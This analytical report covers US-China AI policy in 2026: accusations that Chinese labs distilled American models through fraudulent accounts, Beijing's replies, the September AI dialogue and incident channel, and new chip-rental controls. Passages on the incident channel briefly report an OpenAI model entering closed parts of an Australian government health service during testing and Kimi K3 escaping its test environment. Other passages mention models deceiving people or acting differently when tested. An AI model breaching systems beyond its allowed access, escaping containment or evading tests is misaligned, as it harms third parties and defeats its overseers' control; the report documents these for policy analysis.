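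The argument does challenge Kratsios's accusation, because he said Moonshot had distilled Fable in particular. Fable was new, hard for Chinese laboratories to access and offline for part of the period. Moonshot may still have gained access, but Washington needs better evidence for this claim than for a general one about Claude.

Second, the ministry claims that some Chinese models already lead in certain capabilities, and a company can't have copied an ability that its rivals lack. The ministry's only example is front-end coding, or building the parts of a website or app that users see, and it gives no scores. The public figures are stronger evidence that Chinese models are close behind the leaders than that they are ahead. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 ranked second in the world on Code Arena, where users compare models' code without knowing which model wrote it, and Moonshot itself placed K3 behind two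 American models.

A student model can also overtake its teacher in one skill if its developer adds enough good training of its own. The Fudan center makes a stronger argument for Chinese originality when it points to DeepSeek's designs for making models cheaper to run. Nobody could copy these designs from a rival model's answers, because the answers do not reveal how the model is built. But the American accusation can be true even if Chinese engineers also do original work. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling theft "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models.

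### The facts and the law

The ministry also said that the American charges "lack factual basis" and "have no legal grounding". It had a good case on the first point with regard to K3, because Kratsios had cited government information without publishing it. Several AI experts complained on X about the missing evidence. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's systems, and outsiders without OpenAI's records had little chance of telling.

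Anthropic's February accusation is harder to dismiss. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese rivals, and outsiders cannot easily check its account records. But it gave a number, described the fraudulent accounts and named three companies, including Moonshot. The ministry did not respond to any of these details in July.

On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory with further allegations. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies had targeted versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel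 agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the extraction.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The volume alone does not establish that. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny share. They could still matter a great deal near the end of training, when examples of a strong model working through hard problems are especially useful. After September, it was no longer reasonable to say the charges had no factual basis, although the totals do not show how much of K3 came from Fable.

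The legal claim is stronger. Shen reported that AI experts also argued on X that distillation is not theft of intellectual property because a model's outputs are not copyrighted. The Fudan center says there is no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes the competitor's rights. A House committee had advanced a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April, which suggests that members of Congress did not think existing law was enough.

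But a company that opens accounts under false names and breaks the terms of service may be liable for fraud or breach of contract, regardless of who owns the outputs. Washington can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, without first winning a copyright case. "No legal grounding" is therefore a fair objection to the word "theft", but it is wrong about the government's powers.

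The Fudan center also mentions Anthropic's own copyright trouble. Authors sued the company for downloading about seven million pirated books, and in September 2025 it agreed to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement. Elon Musk later mocked its complaint about distillation by asking how anyone dared to steal what Anthropic had stolen from human programmers. The joke makes Anthropic a less sympathetic victim, but the court's reasoning in the copyright case helps the American side. The judge held that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, and let the claims about pirated copies go ahead. Kratsios similarly distinguishes between learning from a model and getting access to it by deception.

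### American companies and Chinese models

The ministry accused Washington of double standards, saying that "many" American companies had distilled Chinese models in their own research. In July it introduced this claim with "it is understood that" and named no company, so readers could not check it. On September 9, according to Xinhua's Chinese report, the ministry said that American companies' own research reports disclosed heavy distillation of Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) instead refers to the distillation of "a large number of Chinese models", which describes how many models were distilled rather than how heavily. Neither version identifies the research reports.

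The best-known example is Composer 2, which the Fudan center offers as evidence that Americans distill Chinese models too. But Cursor did not need to distill anything, because it further trained the published weights of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released for such uses. Cursor deserves criticism for presenting the model without mentioning where it came from, but that is quite different from using false accounts to get around a ban.

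The same difference weakens the whole charge of double standards. An American company that distills an open Chinese model is usually doing something the owner allows, while Anthropic forbids Chinese laboratories to use Claude at all. The charge is more convincing when it rests on Western precedents. The Fudan center notes that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna were both trained on data generated with OpenAI's models, and objects that the same practice is called "theft" when Chinese companies adopt it. But those were small academic projects whose teams said openly what they had done.

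In August, China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) found another inconsistency. Senior officials had met American AI companies to finalize a voluntary framework for testing models, and the framework left out Chinese open-weight models. The newspaper took the omission as permission for American companies to "use, fine-tune and distill" those models, and as an admission that Chinese AI had become too important to ignore. That reads a lot into the omission, since a framework that American developers join voluntarily would be an odd way to test models developed in China.

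The ministry's last piece of evidence is that Americans themselves opposed the threats. Nearly 200 American startups had asked Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, through the new Little Tech Association, not to ban Chinese open models. The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration* reports that they wanted targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

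The ministry accurately reported the startups' request for access, but that request did not show that Moonshot was innocent, because a startup can believe that Moonshot cheated and still want to use its cheap model. The ministry also cited "large U.S. multinational companies", probably meaning the signatories of a letter that Nvidia published on July 24 with Microsoft, IBM, Meta and others. It did not mention their reason, which, according to Fortune (2026), was that open-weight models are a key to keeping the United States in the lead.

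In the August interview with Guancha.cn, Cai Cuihong of Fudan gives a more realistic picture of these companies than the ministry, which had called them "objective and rational voices". Cai thinks they disagree mainly because their business models differ. Nvidia wants to sell chips, Meta favors open models, and startups fear rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Anthropic supports strict chip controls and wants to stop rivals from distilling its models. In Cai's view, they all accept that China is America's main competitor in AI and disagree only about how to compete and how much to sacrifice.

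### Denying distillation and defending it

In its introduction, CSET points out a tension in the ministry's answer. The ministry "flatly rejects" the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models, but it also argues that distillation is widespread in both countries, which makes the denial harder to believe.

The ministry's wording is a little more careful than CSET's summary. The ministry never says that no Chinese company has distilled an American model. In the Chinese original, it rejects the label of *relying on* distillation and stealing intellectual property, and the only companies it describes as distilling are American. This resembles a lawyer's argument that a client did not do something and that it would have been legal anyway. Both claims can be true, but the second makes the first less believable.

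By September the ministry had mostly moved to the second defense. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use to let models learn from one another, and said it helps poorer countries close the gap in AI. It still rejected the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation, but this denial does not rule out that Chinese companies distilled American models on a smaller scale. The shift also brought the ministry closer to the position of Kratsios, who accepts the technique but objects to how some companies use it.

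The ministry's new complaint was that some American AI companies abuse their market position by putting broad regional restrictions in their user agreements. It also suspected Washington of backing these terms, which it considered unfair. This is a reasonable policy argument, since banning customers from a whole country is indiscriminate. But the complaint also suggests that Chinese developers have a use for the American models, because the ministry would otherwise have less reason to object to the terms.

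The American position has a weakness too. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* shows that the security agencies also recognize distillation as legitimate and useful. Whether a particular case is acceptable depends largely on permission from the company that sells the model, yet the government treats a breach of that company's terms as a national security issue. The ministry objected to this in September, accusing Washington of tying the interests of individual companies to national security.

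### "AI hegemonism" in English

The ministry summed up its case against Washington in one phrase, *rengong zhineng baquan zhuyi xingjing*. The first two words mean artificial intelligence and the next two mean hegemonism. *Xingjing* means conduct, almost always of a bad kind. Three English versions appeared within about a day:

| Translator | English wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MOFCOM | "a typical form of AI hegemonism" | The word for conduct |
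| Xinhua | "a typical form of AI hegemony" | The word for conduct, and the "-ism" |
| CSET | "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere" | The "-ism" |

Xinhua's translation in *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, which uses "AI hegemony", changes the meaning most. "Hegemony" can simply mean a dominant position, which the Trump administration openly wants and would hardly take as an insult, while "hegemonism" is a way of behaving that the Chinese constitution condemns. Caixin's *Business Brief (July 28)* (2026) also uses "AI hegemony", so a foreign reader of the Chinese press was likely to see the weaker term. CSET's translation keeps the idea that the offense lies in what Washington does, but its plain English doesn't show the link to an old political term. "A typical act of AI hegemonism" would be closer to the Chinese than any of the three.

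The commerce ministry's charge of AI hegemonism drew on familiar language. Chinese officials had complained of American technological hegemony for years, and the Chinese edition of the Global Times had put "AI" and "hegemony" together in March 2026. The ministry had previously used other terms, accusing Washington in September 2025 of trying to "maliciously block and suppress" China's chips and AI industry. When the White House first raised distillation in April 2026, the foreign ministry asked it to stop "technological coercion", Xinhua reported.

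No earlier official statement on AI appears to contain the full phrase "AI hegemonism". One likely reason for the stronger word is that the threat was new. Washington had restricted what Chinese companies could buy, and now it was threatening to punish one of them for a product the company had made and was giving away. In its September reply, however, the ministry went back to "technological hegemony" and added a charge of "computing power monopoly".

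The charge of hegemonism fits the way Washington made its threat better than it fits the underlying complaint. Washington announced Moonshot's guilt and discussed the penalty before it showed any evidence, and the word has some justification when a stronger country treats a weaker one's companies this way. Bessent's threat would also have cut American users off from models they wanted. But Anthropic had a real grievance if false accounts were used to distill its models, and a government that helps a company with such a grievance is not dominating anyone. As of July 27, Washington had imposed no sanctions over K3.

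### Three administrations and the language of walls

Cai Cuihong gave the interview to Guancha.cn about two weeks after the ministry's statement, and explained American policy without relying on the idea of hegemonism. The first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations all regarded China as the most important competitor in AI, Cai said, and all treated advanced chips and computing power as matters of national security. From Biden onward, Washington also tried to influence which technology its allies and third countries chose.

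In Trump's first term, Washington focused on who could obtain a technology and acted against particular companies, above all Huawei. Biden's officials focused on what limits a country's AI capabilities and placed controls along the whole supply chain, from chip design and memory to manufacturing equipment. They called this a "small yard" with a high fence, but the controls kept expanding. In his second term, Trump has also begun competing over whose AI the world uses, with more room for personal discretion and deal-making than Biden's rules allowed. An accusation against a free Chinese model fits this last stage because chip controls cannot stop people abroad from downloading it.

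Cai also predicted that Washington might impose a "de facto ban" on Chinese models without announcing one, by using procurement rules, the Entity List, legal liability, security advisories and public pressure to make the models too risky for American companies. Washington used two of these five measures within ten weeks. The September advisory fits the prediction only in part, because it dealt mainly with protecting American models. The order that the Department of Homeland Security issued on October 19 fits it closely, because it told civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and forbade them to buy anything built on DeepSeek's technology.

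Chinese newspapers prefer to call all such measures walls. In March, China Daily's *AI and data governance not zero-sum game* (2026) criticized Washington for "building walls around its own innovation ecosystem" while Silicon Valley companies were building on Chinese models. In June, Wang and Zhang's *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (2026) used the image for a different kind of barrier, the American government's instruction to Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline everywhere.

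The Global Times developed the theme on June 29, less than three weeks before K3, in an article republished as People's Daily Online's *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026). A "DeepSeek moment", by analogy with the shock of the Soviet Sputnik satellite, is when a Chinese team with limited resources produces a model that upsets assumptions about the American lead. The newspaper's new example was GLM-5.2, which it said cost about a sixth as much as comparable American models. One of the model's design features cut the computation per token by a factor of about 2.9 on very long texts. According to the article, "nothing" could stop more such moments.

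The newspaper's best point is that Chinese engineers have learned to do more with each chip because chips are scarce. Its wider figures need more caution. It reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of requests on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 72 to 30 percent in a year. But developers use OpenRouter partly to compare prices, and large customers often buy directly from the American companies, so the drop probably overstates how much business those companies have lost. The newspaper also reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from about 10 percent in 2021 to 41 percent in 2026, which is still less than half.

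The article ends with the question of whether Washington will keep building walls or "start asking what it can learn" from a competitor. It does not discuss distillation, although the dispute was already about learning from a competitor's models. After the October order, the Global Times stopped inviting Washington to learn and mocked it instead. Its editorial, republished by People's Daily Online as *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026), said the order had revealed American "anxiety and powerlessness".

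Other Chinese writers were less triumphant. China Daily's August commentary listed a slow chip industry and a coming shortage of good training data among China's problems, and warned against "mistaking temporary success of one or two models for lasting competitiveness". Cai advised Chinese companies to keep better records of where their technology comes from, because foreign customers care about intellectual property as well as performance. Such records would also be the best way to rebut a false accusation of distillation.

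### Countermeasures and dialogue

The ministry ended its July statement by threatening to take "all necessary measures" against any action that caused "substantive harm" to China's interests. In the next sentence, it said it hoped Washington would honor the consensus reached by the two presidents and "strengthen dialogue and communication on AI".

Beijing's threat was conditional, and accusations alone did not meet the condition, but Washington had reason to take it seriously. On June 22, after the United States had added Chinese companies to its list of "Chinese military companies", China's commerce ministry restricted exports to ten American entities, and Beijing took action against 46 American companies in government procurement, according to MOFCOM (2026). These measures came about five weeks after a friendly summit, so the prospect of AI talks did not guarantee that Beijing would hold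 back.

The combination makes sense as bargaining. The threat gave Washington a reason not to turn Bessent's words into sanctions, and the request made it easier for both sides to treat the dispute as separate from the presidents' agreement. On September 9, the ministry repeated the combination in sharper terms, offering "constructive and professional" discussions on the basis of equality and promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

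Talks were unlikely to settle the dispute over distillation. Cai recommended that the two countries cooperate on cross-border problems where neither would have to open its most sensitive technology, such as human control of nuclear weapons, methods for testing dangerous models and warnings about serious accidents. Cai did not expect the two governments to focus cooperation on core model capabilities or training data soon.

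## The September 2026 agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel

China's commerce ministry offered on September 9, 2026, to discuss AI with the United States. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on September 20 for the eighth round of trade consultations, and their teams also talked about AI. Xi Jinping began a three-day state visit to the United States on September 23. Within a day of its end, both governments had announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These carried out the agreement in principle that they had reached in May.

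### AI inside the trade talks

Chinese officials said almost nothing about the content of the New York discussion. The headline of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) came from one sentence at the end of the report, and that sentence gave no details. On September 24, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong discussed trade subjects such as mutual tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. He then added that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since officials had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

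Different people ran the Geneva talks. According to Geopolitechs, Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired them with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Geopolitechs also lists Chinese participants from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency, the internet regulator and the party's foreign affairs office, but none from the commerce ministry.

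Moving AI into the trade talks put a more senior Chinese official in charge of it. A vice-premier led the Chinese side in New York, while a department head had led it in Geneva. The move also gave AI a forum that kept meeting, since the trade teams had reached their eighth round and the Geneva dialogue had met only once. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the end of the Geneva channel mainly to how it was staffed.

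The drawback is that AI safety now depends on trade relations. A new tariff dispute could also stop the AI talks, and trade negotiators may treat a warning system as something to bargain over. In May, scholars at Fudan University predicted that the dialogue would lean toward trade and export controls. The commerce ministry accused Washington of AI hegemonism as recently as July.

But the chip dispute was part of the AI talks from the start, so the trade setting did not introduce it. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported that the Chinese delegates in Geneva had also protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI.

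AI is probably being discussed alongside tariffs because Trump gave the subject to Bessent, whose Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng, and not because Beijing regards AI as a trade issue. The arrangement still suits Beijing, because it is closer to China's view of AI talks than to Washington's. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China saw the Geneva talks as one pillar of a steadier relationship, much like its earlier climate talks with Washington, while the Americans saw them as specialized work on security risks.

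Scott Singer had criticized China for sending diplomats instead of engineers to Geneva. In New York, trade officials led both delegations, and neither government has said whether any engineers attended.

### The two texts

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit late on Friday, September 25, and the Chinese government published its own list of results on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news story reposted by ChinaTechNews, quotes the AI passages from both.

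| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
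| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The passages match so closely that the negotiators must have worked from a common draft, though each government used its own name for the technology. That is a clear advance on the May summit, after which Beijing took five days to confirm any agreement on AI. This time Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) went out on Saturday as an urgent bulletin. AI was still a modest part of the overall outcome. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives the full Chinese list, places it seventh, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

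Both governments refer to the "next" exchange, so they apparently count the New York discussion as the first. But the Chinese list puts the trade mechanism in point five and the AI dialogue in point seven without connecting them, and it does not specify whether He Lifeng and Bessent would run the November session or hand it to other officials.

The small difference between "by" and "in" November caused some confusion. The Russian news agency Sputnik's Chinese-language report translated the American phrase as "before November", which the Chinese government's wording rules out.

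The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough that American officials can raise dangerous models as a risk and Chinese officials can raise access to chips as a benefit. In the passages on AI, neither government mentions chips, distillation, open-weight models or nuclear weapons. They also do not say who will lead the dialogue or how often it will meet.

The first point on the Chinese list also expands an earlier formula. In May the presidents adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and in September they added that it would rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The White House titled its account of the visit an advance toward "a fair and reciprocal relationship", which is how Trump usually talks about trade. Beijing was therefore willing to add words Trump likes to its most important phrase about the United States, which makes its handling of "super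 intelligence" more revealing.

### "Super intelligence" in Chinese

Trump had introduced the new name, "super intelligence", to the UN General Assembly in a speech on September 22, two days before the White House talks. According to Cailian Press' *特朗普重新定义AI* ("Trump redefines AI", 2026), he complained that the word "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. He said all American government documents would use the new name from then on, and he hoped the rest of the world's would too. Another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the executive order he signed a week later to replace the old term.

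The White House wrote that Xi had agreed to the name as well. When a reporter asked about it on September 26, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the position of the U.S. side" and respects its choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that the parties could talk more to "seek consensus".

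The ministry was politely declining to adopt the name "super intelligence", and Chinese officials went on saying "AI". If the two leaders had already agreed on the name, there would have been no consensus left to seek, and China can respect the American term without using it. In the Chinese text, published by the state broadcaster CCTV, the ministry calls the name a *tifa*, a word for any way of putting things and also for the Party's own set phrases.

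The foreign ministry did not deny the American account outright. Xi may have said something courteous about the name in the meeting that the White House then reported as agreement. There is no public record of what he said about it, so the ministry's careful answer is the best available evidence of what he accepted.

China also has a practical reason to avoid the new name. Cailian Press points out that "super intelligence" was already an established term for AI that surpasses human intelligence, and the usual Chinese translation, *chaoji zhineng*, has the same meaning. A Chinese official who promised a "super intelligence dialogue" would seem to mean a dialogue about machines smarter than people, and an "SI incident" might seem to exclude a failure by an ordinary model. Since the White House uses the term for AI in general, the two texts probably cover the same systems.

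The main Chinese outlets treated the change differently. Xinhua kept to "AI" in its own reports of the agreement and used the American name only when it reported the question about it. Guancha.cn, a nationalist news site, criticized it indirectly. It reported Trump's speech, in which he rejected any global scheme for controlling AI, alongside recent cases of models escaping control or deceiving people and a joint statement in which 20 countries and the European Union asked for AI to stay under human control. They also wanted to share reports of serious incidents and to explore an international body that could set standards and check compliance.

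The criticism was open by October 28, when the state portal China.com.cn carried a commentary titled *改名“超级智能”也绕不开AI治理* (2026), roughly "Renaming it 'super intelligence' cannot get around AI governance." As with the Action Plan of 2025, the ministry stayed out of the dispute and left the criticism to a less authoritative writer.

### Xi on human control

Xi told Trump on September 24 that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reason to cooperate. He said they should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties* (2026), a Xinhua report. He added that they should keep AI under human control and make it serve human progress. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported from the Chinese readout that Xi wanted the two sides to continue their AI dialogue and work together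 to prevent AI misuse. In Xinhua's account, Trump replied that AI affects the future of humanity and that dialogue about it was important.

This was a large change from Busan in October 2025, when Xi mentioned AI only in passing. He now gave AI its own passage, named a risk and proposed a response. His remark about guarding against each other was the closest he came to complaining about export controls. Chinese diplomats had usually made that complaint alongside their requests for AI talks, as Ambassador Xie Feng did in May.

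In Shanghai in July, Xi had warned of loss of control, but with Trump he used the vaguer phrase "human control." This suited both presidents, since Trump could agree to it without accepting any new regulation.

There is some evidence that Chinese officials pressed harder in private. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, told Reuters in a preview of the September talks carried by ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States had "sufficient regulation around the most advanced AI models". This account is second-hand. If it is right, Beijing used its claim to be the responsible power in the negotiations as well as in speeches to developing countries. The concern was reasonable, because the most capable models were American and Washington tested them under voluntary arrangements.

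### Guo Jiakun and Wang Yi on global rules

On September 28 a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether a US-China dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo said that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to Washington through the intergovernmental dialogue "and other channels". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he describes such talks as a path toward "AI for good and for all" and as part of the new relationship between the two countries.

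The question was awkward for Beijing because China had spent years telling poorer countries that a few rich ones should not decide the future of AI among themselves, and it had just agreed to private talks with the richest. Guo's answer lets China hold the talks and keep its position, as long as the two powers discuss their own risks and leave the rules for everyone else to the UN.

Beijing wanted the talks to feed into global governance, but the White House accepted them on the condition that they would not. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

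On October 23, Wang Yi, China's foreign minister and a member of the party's Politburo, went further than Guo, saying that the two countries should guard against risks and also "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His guests were John Thornton, who co-chairs the board of the Asia Society, and Thomas Friedman, a columnist for *The New York Times*. They had come to a forum on global governance in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing.

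Kratsios had ruled that out a month earlier. Wang must have known that the administration would not accept it soon, so he was probably speaking to Americans outside the government and to the other countries at the forum. His proposal also fits poorly with Guo's answer. If China and the United States draft rules for everyone, even informally, the UN will have much less to decide. Xinhua's report does not mention the UN in connection with AI. Wang may have meant that the two countries should prepare ideas for the UN to consider, which would remove the conflict, but he did not say so.

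The change in Wang's tone is easier to interpret. In May 2025, he used a meeting with the president of the Asia Society to attack American chip policy. In October 2026, he met another leader of the society four days after the American order against DeepSeek's products, and Xinhua's report of the meeting contains no complaint about chips or DeepSeek. Xinhua may have left one out, but choosing to publish only the friendly part would also be a signal.

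### What to put on the agenda

Chinese scholars had proposed subjects for the talks since the May summit, including shared methods for testing models and red lines for AI in nuclear command. On September 3, Xiao (2026) argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition and does not have to wait for trust. Xiao thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents with frontier systems multiplied.

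A text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy names two areas where such cooperation might begin. One is cybersecurity, where one government may mistake an accident for an attack, as Xiao had warned before the May summit. The other is biology, where AI could give small groups or even individuals abilities once limited to advanced state laboratories. Both governments have a strong reason to work together on biology, since neither gains if a terrorist group makes a pathogen.

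Biological risk is also a hard subject for China. Bessent had said in May that he wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and anyone can download the best Chinese models. An American delegation that took biological risk seriously would soon ask about open-weight models, which China presents as its gift to the developing world. Chinese negotiators might then have to reconcile limiting that risk with releasing open models, which Xiao and the Tsinghua center do not have to do in an essay.

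Another text from the Tsinghua center describes a supporting role for unofficial dialogues, in which scholars and retired officers can work on how to assess risks and make decisions in a crisis, then pass the results to officials. Participants in the unofficial 2025 meeting in Dubai spent their time on similar work, defining terms and rehearsing emergencies. With no officials named on either side, these groups may have much of the practical knowledge that the new dialogue needs.

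China Daily's October article on the agenda, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), quoted Americans at a Brookings Institution discussion. Kyle Chan recommended "selective sharing", in which the governments would start with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add more later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on loss of control and on models that behave differently when they notice a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable model, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for it. He preferred working on standards and guidelines.

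These proposals overlap a good deal with Chinese ones. Xiao had also favored technical exchanges over a sweeping framework. China Daily may have quoted the Americans because their modest ideas supported Beijing's view that the dialogue could succeed, and because foreign readers find that view more persuasive from an American.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. The Chinese government had not publicly listed either subject, but it would have little reason to refuse them, since Xi had just asked for human control and Chinese officials were reportedly worried about weak American rules.

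### An incident channel without a threshold

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The comparison makes the channel sound more finished than it was, because neither government published a definition of an incident, named anyone who would answer a message, or explained what should happen after a message arrived.

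At the New York talks, the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. That would have set a rough threshold, but neither government included it in the announcement. Chinese officials may have disliked the phrase "national security" because they had accused Washington for years of stretching it to cover ordinary business. The two sides may also have agreed on more than they published.

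Which cases the two governments would have to report depends on how they define an incident. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. The intrusion was serious, but no Chinese system was involved. Washington would have had to tell Beijing under a rule meant to warn both governments about new kinds of failure, but not under one that covers only direct harm to the other country. The broader rule would also cover Kimi K3's escape from its test environment in August.

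Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to promptly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. This works best for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, where the developer can see what went wrong and tell its government. It works poorly for open-weight models, whose developers cannot see how others use the copies. Beijing could not report an incident it did not know about, and might reasonably deny that China was still responsible for the model. This limitation affects China more than the United States because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

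Even when a government knows of an incident, it may hesitate to report it. A warning to Washington that a Chinese model had broken into a bank could protect other banks, but it would give American officials an argument for banning Chinese models. Beijing had seen in the distillation dispute how quickly an accusation against one company could lead to talk of sanctions. American companies would have similar doubts about Chinese officials learning of their failures. A promise not to use alerts as grounds for penalties would help, but neither government has announced one.

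The lack of rules for follow-up could be the most dangerous gap. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries lack a shared understanding of how to respond to an alert, which leaves room for the misreading that Xiao feared. During the visit, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. If a runaway AI system looked like a cyberattack, the incident might fall under that memorandum, the AI channel or both.

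Analysts mostly thought the agreement was still worthwhile. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Samm Sacks of New America had said before the summit that just opening a channel for sharing observations would be an important start. Chan's piecemeal approach also implies that the governments can begin with easy cases and write the rules as they go, at the risk that the first serious incident will come before they have written any. The two governments had not announced a date for the next exchange by November 17, the day before the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting opened in Shenzhen.

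## The November 2026 chip restrictions and the Shenzhen summit

On November 10, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that Trump's upcoming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the new AI dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents while continuing to compete. Six days later, Washington filed a rule, written by the Treasury Department, to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips in other countries.

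The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, as it does most American chip controls. But its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led September's AI talks, so China was discussing AI risk with the official whose department drafted the new controls.

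### What the rule changes

Before the rule, a Chinese company could lawfully rent top Nvidia chips by the hour in Malaysian or Thai data centers, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. This was lawful because the export controls applied to shipping chips, and a rented chip stays in its data center. Washington had moved in May against purchases by Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, but a Chinese company could still rent chips that someone else owned.

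The new measure is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it and which the agency can still amend. It entered into force on November 19, the day Xi and Trump met. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists these changes, among others:

- Suppliers need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or Macau, or to foreign companies with a parent there. The same applies to other countries under an American arms embargo.
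- Suppliers also need a license to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the supplier has to report them.
- Chip factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced chip falls under the controls if Washington has not approved its designer. They now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

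Beijing said little about the last change in its replies, but the change could matter for Chinese self-reliance. A Chinese chip designer without Washington's approval will find it harder to have advanced chips made or packaged abroad, and would then depend more on factories in China.

BIS argues that it is only bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on shipments. That is consistent if the purpose is to deny China computing power, since it then makes no difference whether a chip is in Shanghai or Johor. The rule was also meant to curb smuggling, as it cites a high risk that smugglers will divert chips to China through the five named countries. But smuggling was already illegal and renting was not, so evidence of smuggling does not show that renting was a problem.

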